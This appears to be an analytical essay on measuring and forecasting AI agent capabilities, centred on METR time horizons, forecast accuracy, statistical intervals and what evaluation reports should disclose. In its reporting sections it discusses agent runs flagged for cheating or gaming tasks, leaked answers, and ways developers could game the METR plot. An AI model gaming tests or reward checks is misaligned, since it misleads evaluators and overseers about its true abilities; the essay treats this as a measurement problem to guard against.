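Even with accurate completion times, evaluators have to decide what makes a task long. METR excludes work that people could easily divide among themselves, such as a thousand one-hour mathematics problems or a search for a few facts in ten million words of text.

Ord's rule treats one long task the same as a series of shorter ones with the same total length. If the agent has to get everything right, it has the same chance of success on one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task and forty one-minute ones. An agent that solves 99% of one-hour problems would then have a 0.004% chance of solving a thousand in a row. But failing to solve all thousand isn't much like failing at a thousand-hour project, because the agent would still return about 990 correct answers, and someone could give the remaining problems to another agent.

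The best reason to doubt that success on short tasks predicts success on long ones is that short tasks hardly test memory and self-correction. In a long debugging job, an agent has to remember what it has already tried, and a mistake in the third hour can ruin work done in the thirtieth unless the agent notices it.

An evaluator could test how much difficulty the connections within a task add by giving a model six unrelated 10-minute tasks in one run and comparing the pass rate with that on coherent one-hour tasks from the same field. If the two rates were about equal, the connections would add little difficulty at that length, and Ord's method of adding up minutes would be a reasonable approximation.

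METR's definition of a time horizon becomes unclear for longer tasks. Most jobs that take people months involve other people. As METR points out, a three-year horizon could mean that a model can do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. Results from METR's suite can't distinguish between the two because none of its tasks have the agent work back and forth with a person.

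### Choosing the mix of lengths

Success on short tasks predicts success on moderately longer ones. For GPT-5, the two remaining curves predicted success rates of 20% and 26% on tasks three and a half times its horizon, which is close enough for most purposes. At 14 times its horizon, their predictions differed by a factor of nearly six. If a decision depends on success at a particular task length, the suite therefore needs tasks within a factor of about four of that length.

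Tasks nearest a model's horizon also give the most information about where that horizon is. On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.8, a task four times as long as the horizon gives about 75% as much information as one right at the horizon. The figure falls to 35% at 16 times the horizon and 13% at 64 times. For models with a 40-hour horizon, most tasks should take people between 10 and 160 hours. A few much longer tasks are also worth including, in case difficulty levels off unexpectedly.

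Evaluators can save money by including very few tasks of two to 30 minutes in a suite for today's best models, because those tasks barely differ in difficulty. Tasks under two minutes are useful for a separate purpose, measuring reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabeled. Reporting the reliability result separately would keep a few slips on trivial tasks from changing the estimate for week-long ones.

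Adding tasks improves the estimate of the average pass rate more than adding runs does. In the invented example with two kinds of task, six runs on one task give about as much information about that average as single runs on 1.3 tasks, because runs on the same task so often have the same result. Running each task twice and using the savings to add new tasks would give a better estimate, though computing time costs little compared with building a long task.

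An evaluation suite should include the same kind of work at several lengths, such as repairing a small program, a medium one and a large one. If all the short tasks are quick questions and all the long ones are AI research, nobody can tell whether a model fails the long tasks because they are long or because it is bad at research.

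## Whether past scores predict the abilities of later models

Results on short tasks help predict how a model will do on moderately longer ones, but forecasters also want to predict the abilities of models that don't exist yet. Some plot the best scores against release dates and extend the line. Others predict a model's score on a test from the computing power used to train it or from its scores on other tests.

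### Extending the line

If time horizons double every $d$ months, they grow by a factor of $2^{m/d}$ in $m$ months. In March 2025, METR found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Faisal, the doubling time in November 2026 was about 3.6 months. The first rate multiplies horizons by 3.3 in a year and the second by ten.

A forecaster could have started from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 and extended the line by 15 months, to November 2026. The answer depends on the growth rate and on which version of METR's suite supplied the starting point:

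| GPT-5's horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 17 minutes (version 1.0) | 10 hours | 41 hours |
| 3 hours 34 minutes (version 1.1) | 16 hours | 64 hours |

The best models in METR's November release reached about 40 hours, or a working week. The forecast from the seven-month trend was therefore too low by a factor of 2.5 to four. The 3.6-month rate gives 41 hours, which is close to the actual result, but nobody could have made that forecast in August 2025 because the rate comes from data that include the later models. The 41-hour calculation also starts from a result on a suite that METR has since replaced. From the revised starting point, reaching 40 hours in 15 months takes a doubling every 4.3 months.

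January 2026 offers a fairer test. METR then published several growth rates, which differed in how far back they went. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, at 5.3 hours. Extending each rate from there gives:

| Models counted | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Time from Opus 4.5 to a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 19 months |
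| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 12.5 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | 8.5 months |

The trend since 2023 gave the best forecast, but nobody could have known in January that 2023 was the right starting year, and the choice of year changes the forecast nearly fivefold. A developer that needed a year to prepare safeguards for 40-hour models would have had seven months to spare if the slowest trend held, but would already have been too late when Opus 4.5 came out if the fastest did.

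The outcome is also uncertain, because a shared error in METR's estimated human times could put the true figure anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. That range covers almost the whole spread of forecasts in the table, so the November result can't firmly rule out any of them. Such an error wouldn't change the growth rate measured within one suite, but it would affect a growth rate calculated from two suites if only one of them had the error.

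### How published forecasts have done

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours, and she raised her estimate a bit because recent progress might be faster. November's 40 hours matches her 80th percentile, so her forecast was low but not wildly low.

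Cotra's revised forecast may have been worse than her first. In March, after Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, she guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure them. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 12-hour horizon would reach 82 hours in ten months. But Opus 4.6's horizon was only about seven hours when the public tasks were excluded, and the same growth would bring that to 48. Cotra also had other evidence, such as agents that had built a web browser and a compiler, but a single noisy result near a task suite's limit is easy to mistake for faster progress.

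METR's own staff were cautious as well. In an informal poll in late 2025, when the longest published horizon was under three hours, about a dozen of them gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32. Both have happened. A Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), gives them

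$$\frac{(1-0.68)^2 + (1-0.29)^2}{2} \approx 0.30$$

Someone who answered 50% to both questions would have scored 0.25, where lower is better. Two related questions are too few to judge anyone by. The staff saw roughly a 40% chance that the questions would have no clear answer, partly because METR might not have enough long tasks. This was the case from May to November.

Some forecasts have also been too high. At the start of 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought there were good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant horizons of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. He then decided that the year's gains might be a one-time bump and expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5, that rate would lead to horizons of 15 to 23 hours by November 2026, depending on the suite,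 so his second forecast was probably too low.

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own for a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did the same for an earlier survey. Some of their results:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
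|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% (survey median) | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |

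Most of the errors are in the same direction, but that doesn't justify adding a fixed correction to every forecast, since the survey was almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025. Developers were also trying hard to beat these benchmarks, so they are weak evidence about abilities that nobody was working on.

Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast midway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how percentage scores grow. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, but came to see it as the same size as one from 10% to 20%.

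Plotting scores as log-odds, $\ln(P/(1-P))$, avoids this second mistake because steady progress in ability then gives a roughly straight line. FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% over 2025, or from −3.9 to −0.4 in log-odds. Extending that trend by nine months predicts 91% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%, while a straight line through the percentages predicts only 70%. But the 2% leaves out OpenAI's o3 model, which had scored 24%. Starting from 24%, the log-odds method predicts 55%, so a trend based on two points is unreliable even on a better scale.

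Forecasting a score is also easier than forecasting what a model with that score will be able to do. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. He reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd himself had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He hadn't expected FrontierMath to saturate so fast, and he had thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new results. A perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would have corrected only the first of these expectations.

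### Predicting from computing power and from other tests

Forecasts from computing power began with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error in predicting text to the computing power and data used to train it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes using such a law to predict the model's pass rate on a set of coding problems, based on the results of much smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. A developer can make such a prediction because it knows exactly how it trained each model.

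In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed "observational scaling laws", which let outsiders make forecasts from the published scores of existing models. They found that a single weighted combination of benchmark scores, the first principal component, explained about 80% of the variation between models. This combination is similar to the Epoch index. The method's main drawback for forecasting is that someone has to test a new family of models on several benchmarks before the method can predict anything else about that family.

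Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to predict the best score on a benchmark at a given time. Two predict the score directly from either computing power or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then use that to predict the score. They tried two such measures, the first principal component and the rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

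They judged the methods by back-testing, which means making forecasts from old data alone and checking them against what came next. They sorted 38 models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error for the best models, in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | From computing power | From release date |
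|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the chat rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date reflects both growing computing power and better algorithms, though it has no direct effect on ability. The measure of computing power covers only the first stage of training, so it omits later reinforcement learning and the computing a model uses while working on a task. Outsiders also no longer know this figure for most leading models.

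The advantage of the two-step methods looks puzzling once the equations are written out. They predict ability $z$ from the date $t$ with a straight line, and the score from ability with an S-shaped curve:

$$z = a + bt, \qquad \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = c + kz$$

Substituting the first into the second gives

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = (c + ka) + kb\,t$$

This is a straight line in $t$, the same form that the direct method uses, so the two-step method reduces the error from 12.5 points to 8.2 because it uses more data, not because its curve has a better shape. It fits the line to the best models but the S-curve to all of them, since even a mediocre model shows how a given level of ability translates into a score. Evaluators who test only the newest and strongest models miss this information.

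Pimpale and colleagues then forecast the results of AI agents for January 2026, using release dates and chat ratings. They made one set of forecasts for agents with simple software and another for the best publicly known software. OpenAI's audit and Epoch AI's review supply the actual scores for about that time:

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple software | Forecast, best software | Best actual score |
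|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |

The SWE-bench Verified forecast was six points too high, which is respectable for a forecast made eleven months ahead. But Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a perfect agent could score 100%, and OpenAI's audit suggests that an honest agent could reach only about 84%. If so, no agent could have met the forecast honestly, and the actual score of 80.9% was close to the maximum. Progress was then probably faster than the forecast implied, though leaked answers make even this uncertain. A few dozen broken tasks can thus make a forecast seem to overestimate progress when it actually underestimated it.

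The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that better software made much less difference on Cybench than on SWE-bench Verified, and suspected that few people had yet tried hard to improve agents' Cybench results. A trend line fitted to results from weak elicitation mostly predicts how later models will score with weak elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, where people had tried hard to improve results, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents with the best software to reach 90% around March 2026 and agents with simple software to reach it in January 2028, nearly two years later.

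The third benchmark is RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The central estimate was that agents would match the expert standard around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval is so wide that few decisions about safeguards would be the same at both ends.

Forecasters have since used the Epoch index similarly, converting its values into METR time horizons and extending the trend. Naam's complaint about overlong horizons is about these predictions. Both the conversion and the trend add error, and nobody can check the longest predictions until METR has tasks that long.

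### Why trends break

New training methods are the best-documented reason that forecasts based on past scores fail. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before reasoning models, and warned that their forecasts might therefore underestimate the pace of progress. The method that judged ability from transcripts badly underestimated the first reasoning models in mathematics.

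A new method can raise the growth rate temporarily. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argues that this happened with reinforcement learning. Developers initially used little computing power for it and could multiply that amount quickly, so horizons began to double about every 3.5 months. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of all computing power, the amount it uses can grow only as fast as the total, and the old seven-month doubling time should return. Two years of the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise be. The essay predicted that the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027. Judging by the 3.6-month figure, it hadn't come by November 2026.

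While a rise is happening, a forecaster can't tell from the chart whether it will last. Information about its cause, such as the share of training that goes to reinforcement learning, would help, but developers rarely publish it.

The measured trend can also change because the tasks changed. When METR moved from version 1.0 of its suite to version 1.1, the estimated doubling time of horizons for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the estimated growth from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. Both estimates used mostly the same models, but older models had shorter horizons on the new suite and newer models had longer ones. The change in doubling time is within the old margin of error, but a forecaster who saw only the two rates might have concluded that progress had sped up.

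AI may also be speeding up the research that produces better AI. If each generation of models shortens the wait for the next, growth is faster than exponential and hard to foresee from past data. Suppose horizons double in four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year, horizons would be about ten times as long, compared with eight times under a steady four-month doubling. METR's error bars are far too wide to show that difference. After two years, horizons would be about 415 times as long, compared with 64 times under the steady doubling.

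Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed their forecasts sharply after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In August the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. After the assessment, all of them expected it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They used METR's estimates that progress had doubled in speed and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the change to calculate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$). The forecast depends heavily on these two uncertain numbers about one company, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind them.

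Time horizons so far show less acceleration. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, and METR's January estimates for models since 2024 were already 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one. This is some evidence against a large industry-wide acceleration during 2026, but it is weak because the November figure comes from a different suite. The figures are also compatible with a real acceleration at Anthropic alone.

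### Building a series that forecasters can use

Evaluators can't prevent trends from breaking, but they can make it easier to tell whether the models or the test changed. The simplest way is to keep old tasks and old models in the series. Version 1.1 of METR's suite shares 155 tasks with version 1.0, and METR left 102 of those unchanged. If METR published the trend on these 102 tasks beside the trend on the full suite, readers could see how much of the faster growth came from the new tasks. The unchanged tasks are mostly too easy for the newest models, so this comparison works for only a generation or two of models after each revision.

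Old models are harder to keep because companies withdraw them, which is partly why METR retested fewer than half of its models on version 1.1. Evaluators could rely on open-weight models, which anyone can store and run for as long as the software works, and ask developers for continued access to a few closed ones. The series should also include weaker models because they show how scores change with ability, which is why the two-step forecasts did well.

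Forecasters should also test their methods on data that wasn't used to fit them, and over the same length of time they need to forecast. Some of the test windows in Pimpale and colleagues' back-tests were only two months long, so they provided little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead. If a developer needs twelve months to build safeguards, the test should hide the last twelve months of results and check how well the method predicts them. Data for such tests quickly runs out, because few models lead the field in any year. Using several benchmarks helps somewhat, although a new training method tends to cause forecast errors on many of them at once.

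A back-test is also weak because its designer knows the outcomes and can keep adjusting the method until it would have worked. Publishing forecasts in advance prevents this. Before testing each new model, an evaluator could post the horizon it expects and an 80% interval, which takes little effort. After ten models, about eight results should have fallen inside their intervals. If the intervals are well calibrated and the errors are independent, five or fewer results would fall inside only 3% of the time. If the intervals really capture only half of the outcomes, that would happen 62% of the time. Ten forecasts are therefore enough to detect overconfidence this serious more often than not.

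A forecast has to specify the task suite, the agent software, the reliability level, and how it will be resolved if the suite saturates first. METR's staff were right to worry about saturation. A question about "the longest horizon at the end of 2026" could have resolved to "at least 16 hours" because the suite had no longer tasks, and forecasters who had predicted 24 hours and 100 hours could both have claimed success.

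## What a report of results should state

Forecasters depend on what evaluators publish, and evaluators have to decide how much to publish besides the headline number. A single number is easy to remember and act on, and METR chose a simple curve partly so that people could understand its method. But if the method has a fault, readers who have only the number can't correct it or tell how far off it is.

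### How METR computes its intervals

METR's intervals show roughly how much a model's horizon might have changed if METR had happened to pick other tasks of the same sort. The 228 tasks belong to about 80 families, each with one to 20 similar tasks. METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the one it has:

1. Draw families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
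2. Draw tasks within each chosen family in the same way.
3. Draw attempts within each chosen task.
4. Fit the curve to these results and record the horizon.

The interval is the middle 95% of the horizons recorded over many repetitions. METR draws families first because a model that passes one task in a family will often pass the others. If it drew single attempts from the full set, it would treat 20 versions of one problem as 20 independent results, and the interval would be too narrow. METR also weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

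### Telling two models apart

Critics say METR's intervals are too wide to separate models that any user could tell apart. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly better. The critics also complained that METR's chart cut off the top of the interval for Opus 4.6. A METR researcher replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so the differences between models are generally significant, and that the best fix is probably to present the uncertainty more clearly.

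The statistics support this reply. If METR happened to choose tasks that suit AI, every model's horizon is too long, and the error partly cancels when we divide one horizon by another. Suppose that each model's interval runs from half its estimate to twice its estimate, and that the errors of two models have a correlation of $\rho$. The interval for the ratio of their horizons then extends in each direction by a factor of

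$$2^{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}$$

The factor is 2.7 with no correlation, 2.0 with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.6 with a correlation of 0.75. METR describes the error bars for comparisons as "a bit smaller", which suggests a correlation somewhat above 0.5. Two models whose horizons differ by a factor of two would then be just about distinguishable, even though their separate intervals overlap a lot. METR also warns that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

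Readers can't calculate an interval for the ratio of two models' time horizons from the published intervals, because METR resamples separately for each model. They need each model's results on each task, so that they can repeatedly resample the task families, using the same sample for both models, and record the ratio each time. METR could also publish an interval for each new model's lead over the previous best, which would answer the critics more directly than a wider chart.

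### The March 2026 correction

When METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20, it put the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval that reached 98 hours. Eleven days later, having fixed a fault in how it fitted the curve to the same results, METR lowered the estimate to about 12 hours and the top of the interval to about 66.

METR's method is supposed to pick the horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely. Until March 3 the code in effect maximized

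$$10\,\ell(h, \beta) - \beta^2$$

where $\ell$ is the weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits. The second term is a penalty on steep curves, a technique called regularization. It made every curve slightly too flat.

Suppose a strong model passes 70% of four-hour tasks and the fitted curve goes through that point. The curve falls to 50% at 11.5 hours if its slope is 0.8, and at 13.4 hours if the penalty flattens the slope to 0.7. For a weaker model that passes 30% of four-hour tasks, the same flattening shortens the 50% horizon from 1.4 hours to 1.2. The penalty therefore made strong models look stronger and weak ones weaker. When METR made the penalty negligible by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

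The change was small for forecasting, since it lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by about a quarter of a doubling, or five weeks of progress at the rate METR had measured since 2023. It could have mattered more for a decision. A developer with a threshold of two working weeks (80 hours) would have found that threshold inside the interval in February and outside it in March. An upper limit that moves this much with one setting in the code is not a sound basis for ruling out that a model has reached a threshold, especially in a range where the suite has no tasks.

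### How other assumptions move the estimate

METR followed the correction with a note on what else could change its results. These are some of its estimates for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As first published | about 14.5 hours |
| Without the penalty | 12 hours |
| Same slope for every model | a little over 8 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
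| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5.3 hours |

To adjust for errors in the human times, METR first estimated that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. It then added more noise to the times, creating 200 altered data sets at each noise level, and measured how the horizon changed. Extra noise lengthened the horizon on average, so METR extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no noise. This estimate is very rough, and METR couldn't rule out that the true adjustment is zero or that it is a 60% cut.

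The bootstrap doesn't account for any of these choices, because it varies only which results go into the calculation. As METR points out, most of the alternatives still give estimates inside the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though its lowest combination gives 5 hours 9 minutes, just below the interval. The interval also misleads readers about the likely direction of error, because it extends much further above the 12-hour estimate than below it, while nearly every alternative analysis lowers the estimate. METR could have stated beside the headline number that other reasonable methods mostly give shorter horizons.

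### What outsiders did with the data

METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so anyone can refit the curves. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, an outside paper, reanalyzes 18 models with a different kind of curve and still finds that horizons double roughly every four months, so the growth rate doesn't seem to depend much on METR's choice of curve.

Long-range forecasts and 80% horizons held up less well. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses item response theory to fit four trend shapes to METR's results. One levels off and others speed up. All four fit the past almost equally well but give very different forecasts. One of METR's researchers suggested that results going back to 2019 might count against some of the shapes, but the four still fit about equally well when the older data was added.

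The same reanalysis found that "80% success" can mean two things. It can be the task length at which a model passes 80% of its attempts at a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it passes 80% of its attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The second length is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first definition gave 21 minutes and the second gave 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported 15 minutes.

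A statistician who works with METR agreed that the second definition is right, but the statistician's own model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. A likely reason for the disagreement is that the outside analyst had pooled tasks that people had completed under timed conditions with tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. A column in METR's file distinguishes the two, but the statistician admitted that its name was not very clear. Published data is much less useful if outsiders can't tell what the columns mean.

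Outsiders also couldn't test for the contractor bias that ErnestScribbler described, because METR's public file gives the average of the successful human times for each task but not the individual times.

### What to publish, and what it guards against

A report should give the result for each task, because some tasks may later turn out to be broken. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks and an audit later finds that 20 of the tasks are faulty. Readers who have only the total can work out only that the model's score on the other 80 is between 62.5% and 87.5%. A list of which tasks the model passed and failed would let them calculate it exactly.

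A count of tasks at each level of difficulty shows where the measure is reliable. Of METR's 228 tasks, 82 take people less than four minutes and are almost useless for estimating a 12-hour time horizon. METR stated the limit directly in its notice about measurements above 16 hours, but a count would have let readers see that results were approaching it.

Readers need to know how the model was elicited and what budget it had, because a low score may reflect a poor setup. Carro and colleagues recommend reporting the model's exact version, how the evaluators accessed it, its settings and tools, the full prompts and the computing budget. METR checks whether each model had enough budget. Evaluators could also publish the share of failed runs that ended at the budget limit. If it is 2%, a bigger budget would probably change little, but if it is 60%, the score reflects the budget more than the model,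 and readers need to see how scores rise with budget.

Evaluators should publish the score twice, once counting runs flagged for gaming as successes and once counting them as failures. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to find suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. Suppose that in 40 runs on long tasks, a model passes 22 honestly, fails 10 and cheats on 8. Its pass rate is 75% if the cheating counts as success and 55% if it counts as failure. Leaving out the eight runs gives 69%, but unlike the other two figures, this assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others if it hadn't cheated.

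Human baselines depend on conventions that readers can't guess. METR uses geometric means for its human times, and estimates that ordinary averages would make them about 25% longer. It also leaves out failed attempts, because contractors often failed for reasons it considered irrelevant. A report should therefore state how many people tried each task, how many finished, their individual times, and which task lengths are only estimates.

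A report with redactions should describe what is missing and which conclusions depend on it. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worked from the unredacted text and summarized what Anthropic had removed from the public version. But a list of redactions can miss most of what is hidden. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February risk report, yet the report relied substantially on unpublished test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR tried to mark each place where such evidence had influenced its own conclusions, which is more useful to readers than a count of redactions.

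| Failure | What readers can still conclude | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Models pass nearly everything | Ability is at least as high as the hardest well-covered level | Number of tasks at each level, and "at least" in the headline |
| Models fail everything | Success is rare with this setup | Number of attempts, partial progress, proof that the tasks are solvable |
| Weak elicitation | Ability is at least this high | Software, prompts, budget, share of runs that hit the limit |
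| Gaming | The honest score lies between two limits | Scores with flagged runs as passes and as failures |
| Leaked answers | Scores on private tasks may still be sound | Public and private tasks scored separately |
| Broken tasks | Results on the sound tasks | Results for each task, and every change to the suite |
| Wrong human times | The order of models, and the growth rate if the error is constant | Individual times, failed attempts, which times are estimates |
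| Faulty analysis | Everything, once somebody refits the data | Data, code, and old and new results side by side |
| Withheld evidence | Only what the public evidence supports | What is missing and which conclusions need it |

### Two templates for reports

Carro and colleagues' 2025 framework works as a checklist for much of this. It divides an evaluation into its target, the task, the system tested, the inputs, the judging of outputs, the measurement and the analysis of results. It is meant to describe existing practice without imposing a format, and it mainly helps by making gaps visible. For example, an evaluator who reports a model's name but not its tools has not fully described the system tested. The framework also recommends publishing the system's outputs so that others can score them by different criteria.

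Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card is shorter and concerns the reasoning behind a score. Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to justify four decisions:

- What a higher score means.
- Whether the tasks have a structure, such as different skills or levels of difficulty.
- Which sources of variation, such as phrasing or settings, the evaluators averaged over and which they held fixed.
- Whether the conclusions survive under another plausible theory of capability.

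METR's horizon would fit the card fairly well. A higher score means success on tasks that take people longer, and task length provides the structure. METR averages over repeated runs and generally keeps the agent software fixed for a given model. Its March note supplies the fourth entry, though METR published it a year after the first horizons.

Jo and Wilson's tests show why the fourth decision belongs on the card. They scored seven small open models on eight kinds of task. Plain averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike. But when they estimated separate skills, scores for social reasoning rose markedly after they added "world knowledge" as another skill that could explain the same failures. Someone who saw only the analysis without world knowledge would have attributed those failures to poor social reasoning.

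It seems reasonable to require the card only when a score is shared outside the team that produced it. An engineer who runs a benchmark every night to see whether a change helped may find filling it in excessive. Jo and Wilson consider such quick tests legitimate, but they say that people often reuse the scores to support bigger claims, and then the unstated assumptions matter.

### Deciding on the response in advance

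Neither template asks evaluators to write down beforehand what anyone will do about each possible result. Without that step, a developer that wants to release a model can choose the interpretation that allows it. If the threshold is a horizon of 40 hours, the interval for Opus 4.5 (2.8 to 12 hours) is clearly below it, but the interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) includes it. One person could accurately report that Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is 12 hours, safely below the threshold, and another could accurately report that the test did not rule out 40 hours. A rule written in advance would settle which report counts, for example by treating a model as above the threshold whenever the interval includes it.

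The rule should also limit repeat attempts. If a test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and a developer may run five independent tests and rely on any that clears it, the chance of a wrong clearance rises to 23%. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 had a similar weakness, because the company followed up only with respondents whose answers implied more risk. A plan to question all 16 respondents again, or none, would have removed that bias.

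Inconclusive results need their own response because they are common and because the response affects how hard people try to avoid them. If unclear results lead to stronger safeguards, a developer has a reason to improve the test, which it would mostly lack if it could release the model anyway.

However, fixed responses can lock in a mistake, such as a wrong threshold or a question that is too narrow. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February argument overlooked that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. A rule about full automation would have missed that risk even if followed perfectly. Developers should be able to change a rule, but they should publish the reason and make the change before they see the next model's results.

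Evaluators can also commit in advance to publishing their results. METR's policy is to publish a model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. This makes it harder to withhold an unwelcome result, but METR must still judge which estimates are good enough. As of its May update, METR had no horizons for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. It says its capacity is limited, but readers can't tell which of these models it never tested and which it tested without getting a usable result. METR could fix this with little effort by adding a line on each model's status.

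### What openness costs

The more an evaluator reveals about its tasks, the easier they are to train on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range and that their topics were public. A developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on those topics without making the model much better at other work.

Evaluators can publish results without publishing the tasks. METR releases its scores but keeps the instructions and solutions for about 85% of its task suite private. The public tasks also help detect leaks, since a model that has trained on them should do suspiciously well on them, but finding the cause of a high score takes further work. On four public AI research tasks, Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100% of its attempts, while Opus 4.5 had passed between none and half. Simple checks by METR found no sign of memorized answers, and METR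 suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at this type of task.

A developer may have good reasons to keep details of its training confidential, and transcripts from a biology or hacking test could help an attacker. In these cases, an outside reviewer with full access can confirm that the public summary is fair, as METR has tried to do for Anthropic, though readers then have to trust the reviewer.

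Delay is the easiest drawback to reduce. A release decision may be due before people can review every flagged run and complete all the alternative analyses. An evaluator can publish a provisional score with both treatments of the flagged runs and add the remaining analyses later. Most of the other items, such as results for each task and the budget for each run, are already in the evaluator's files when the score is ready.
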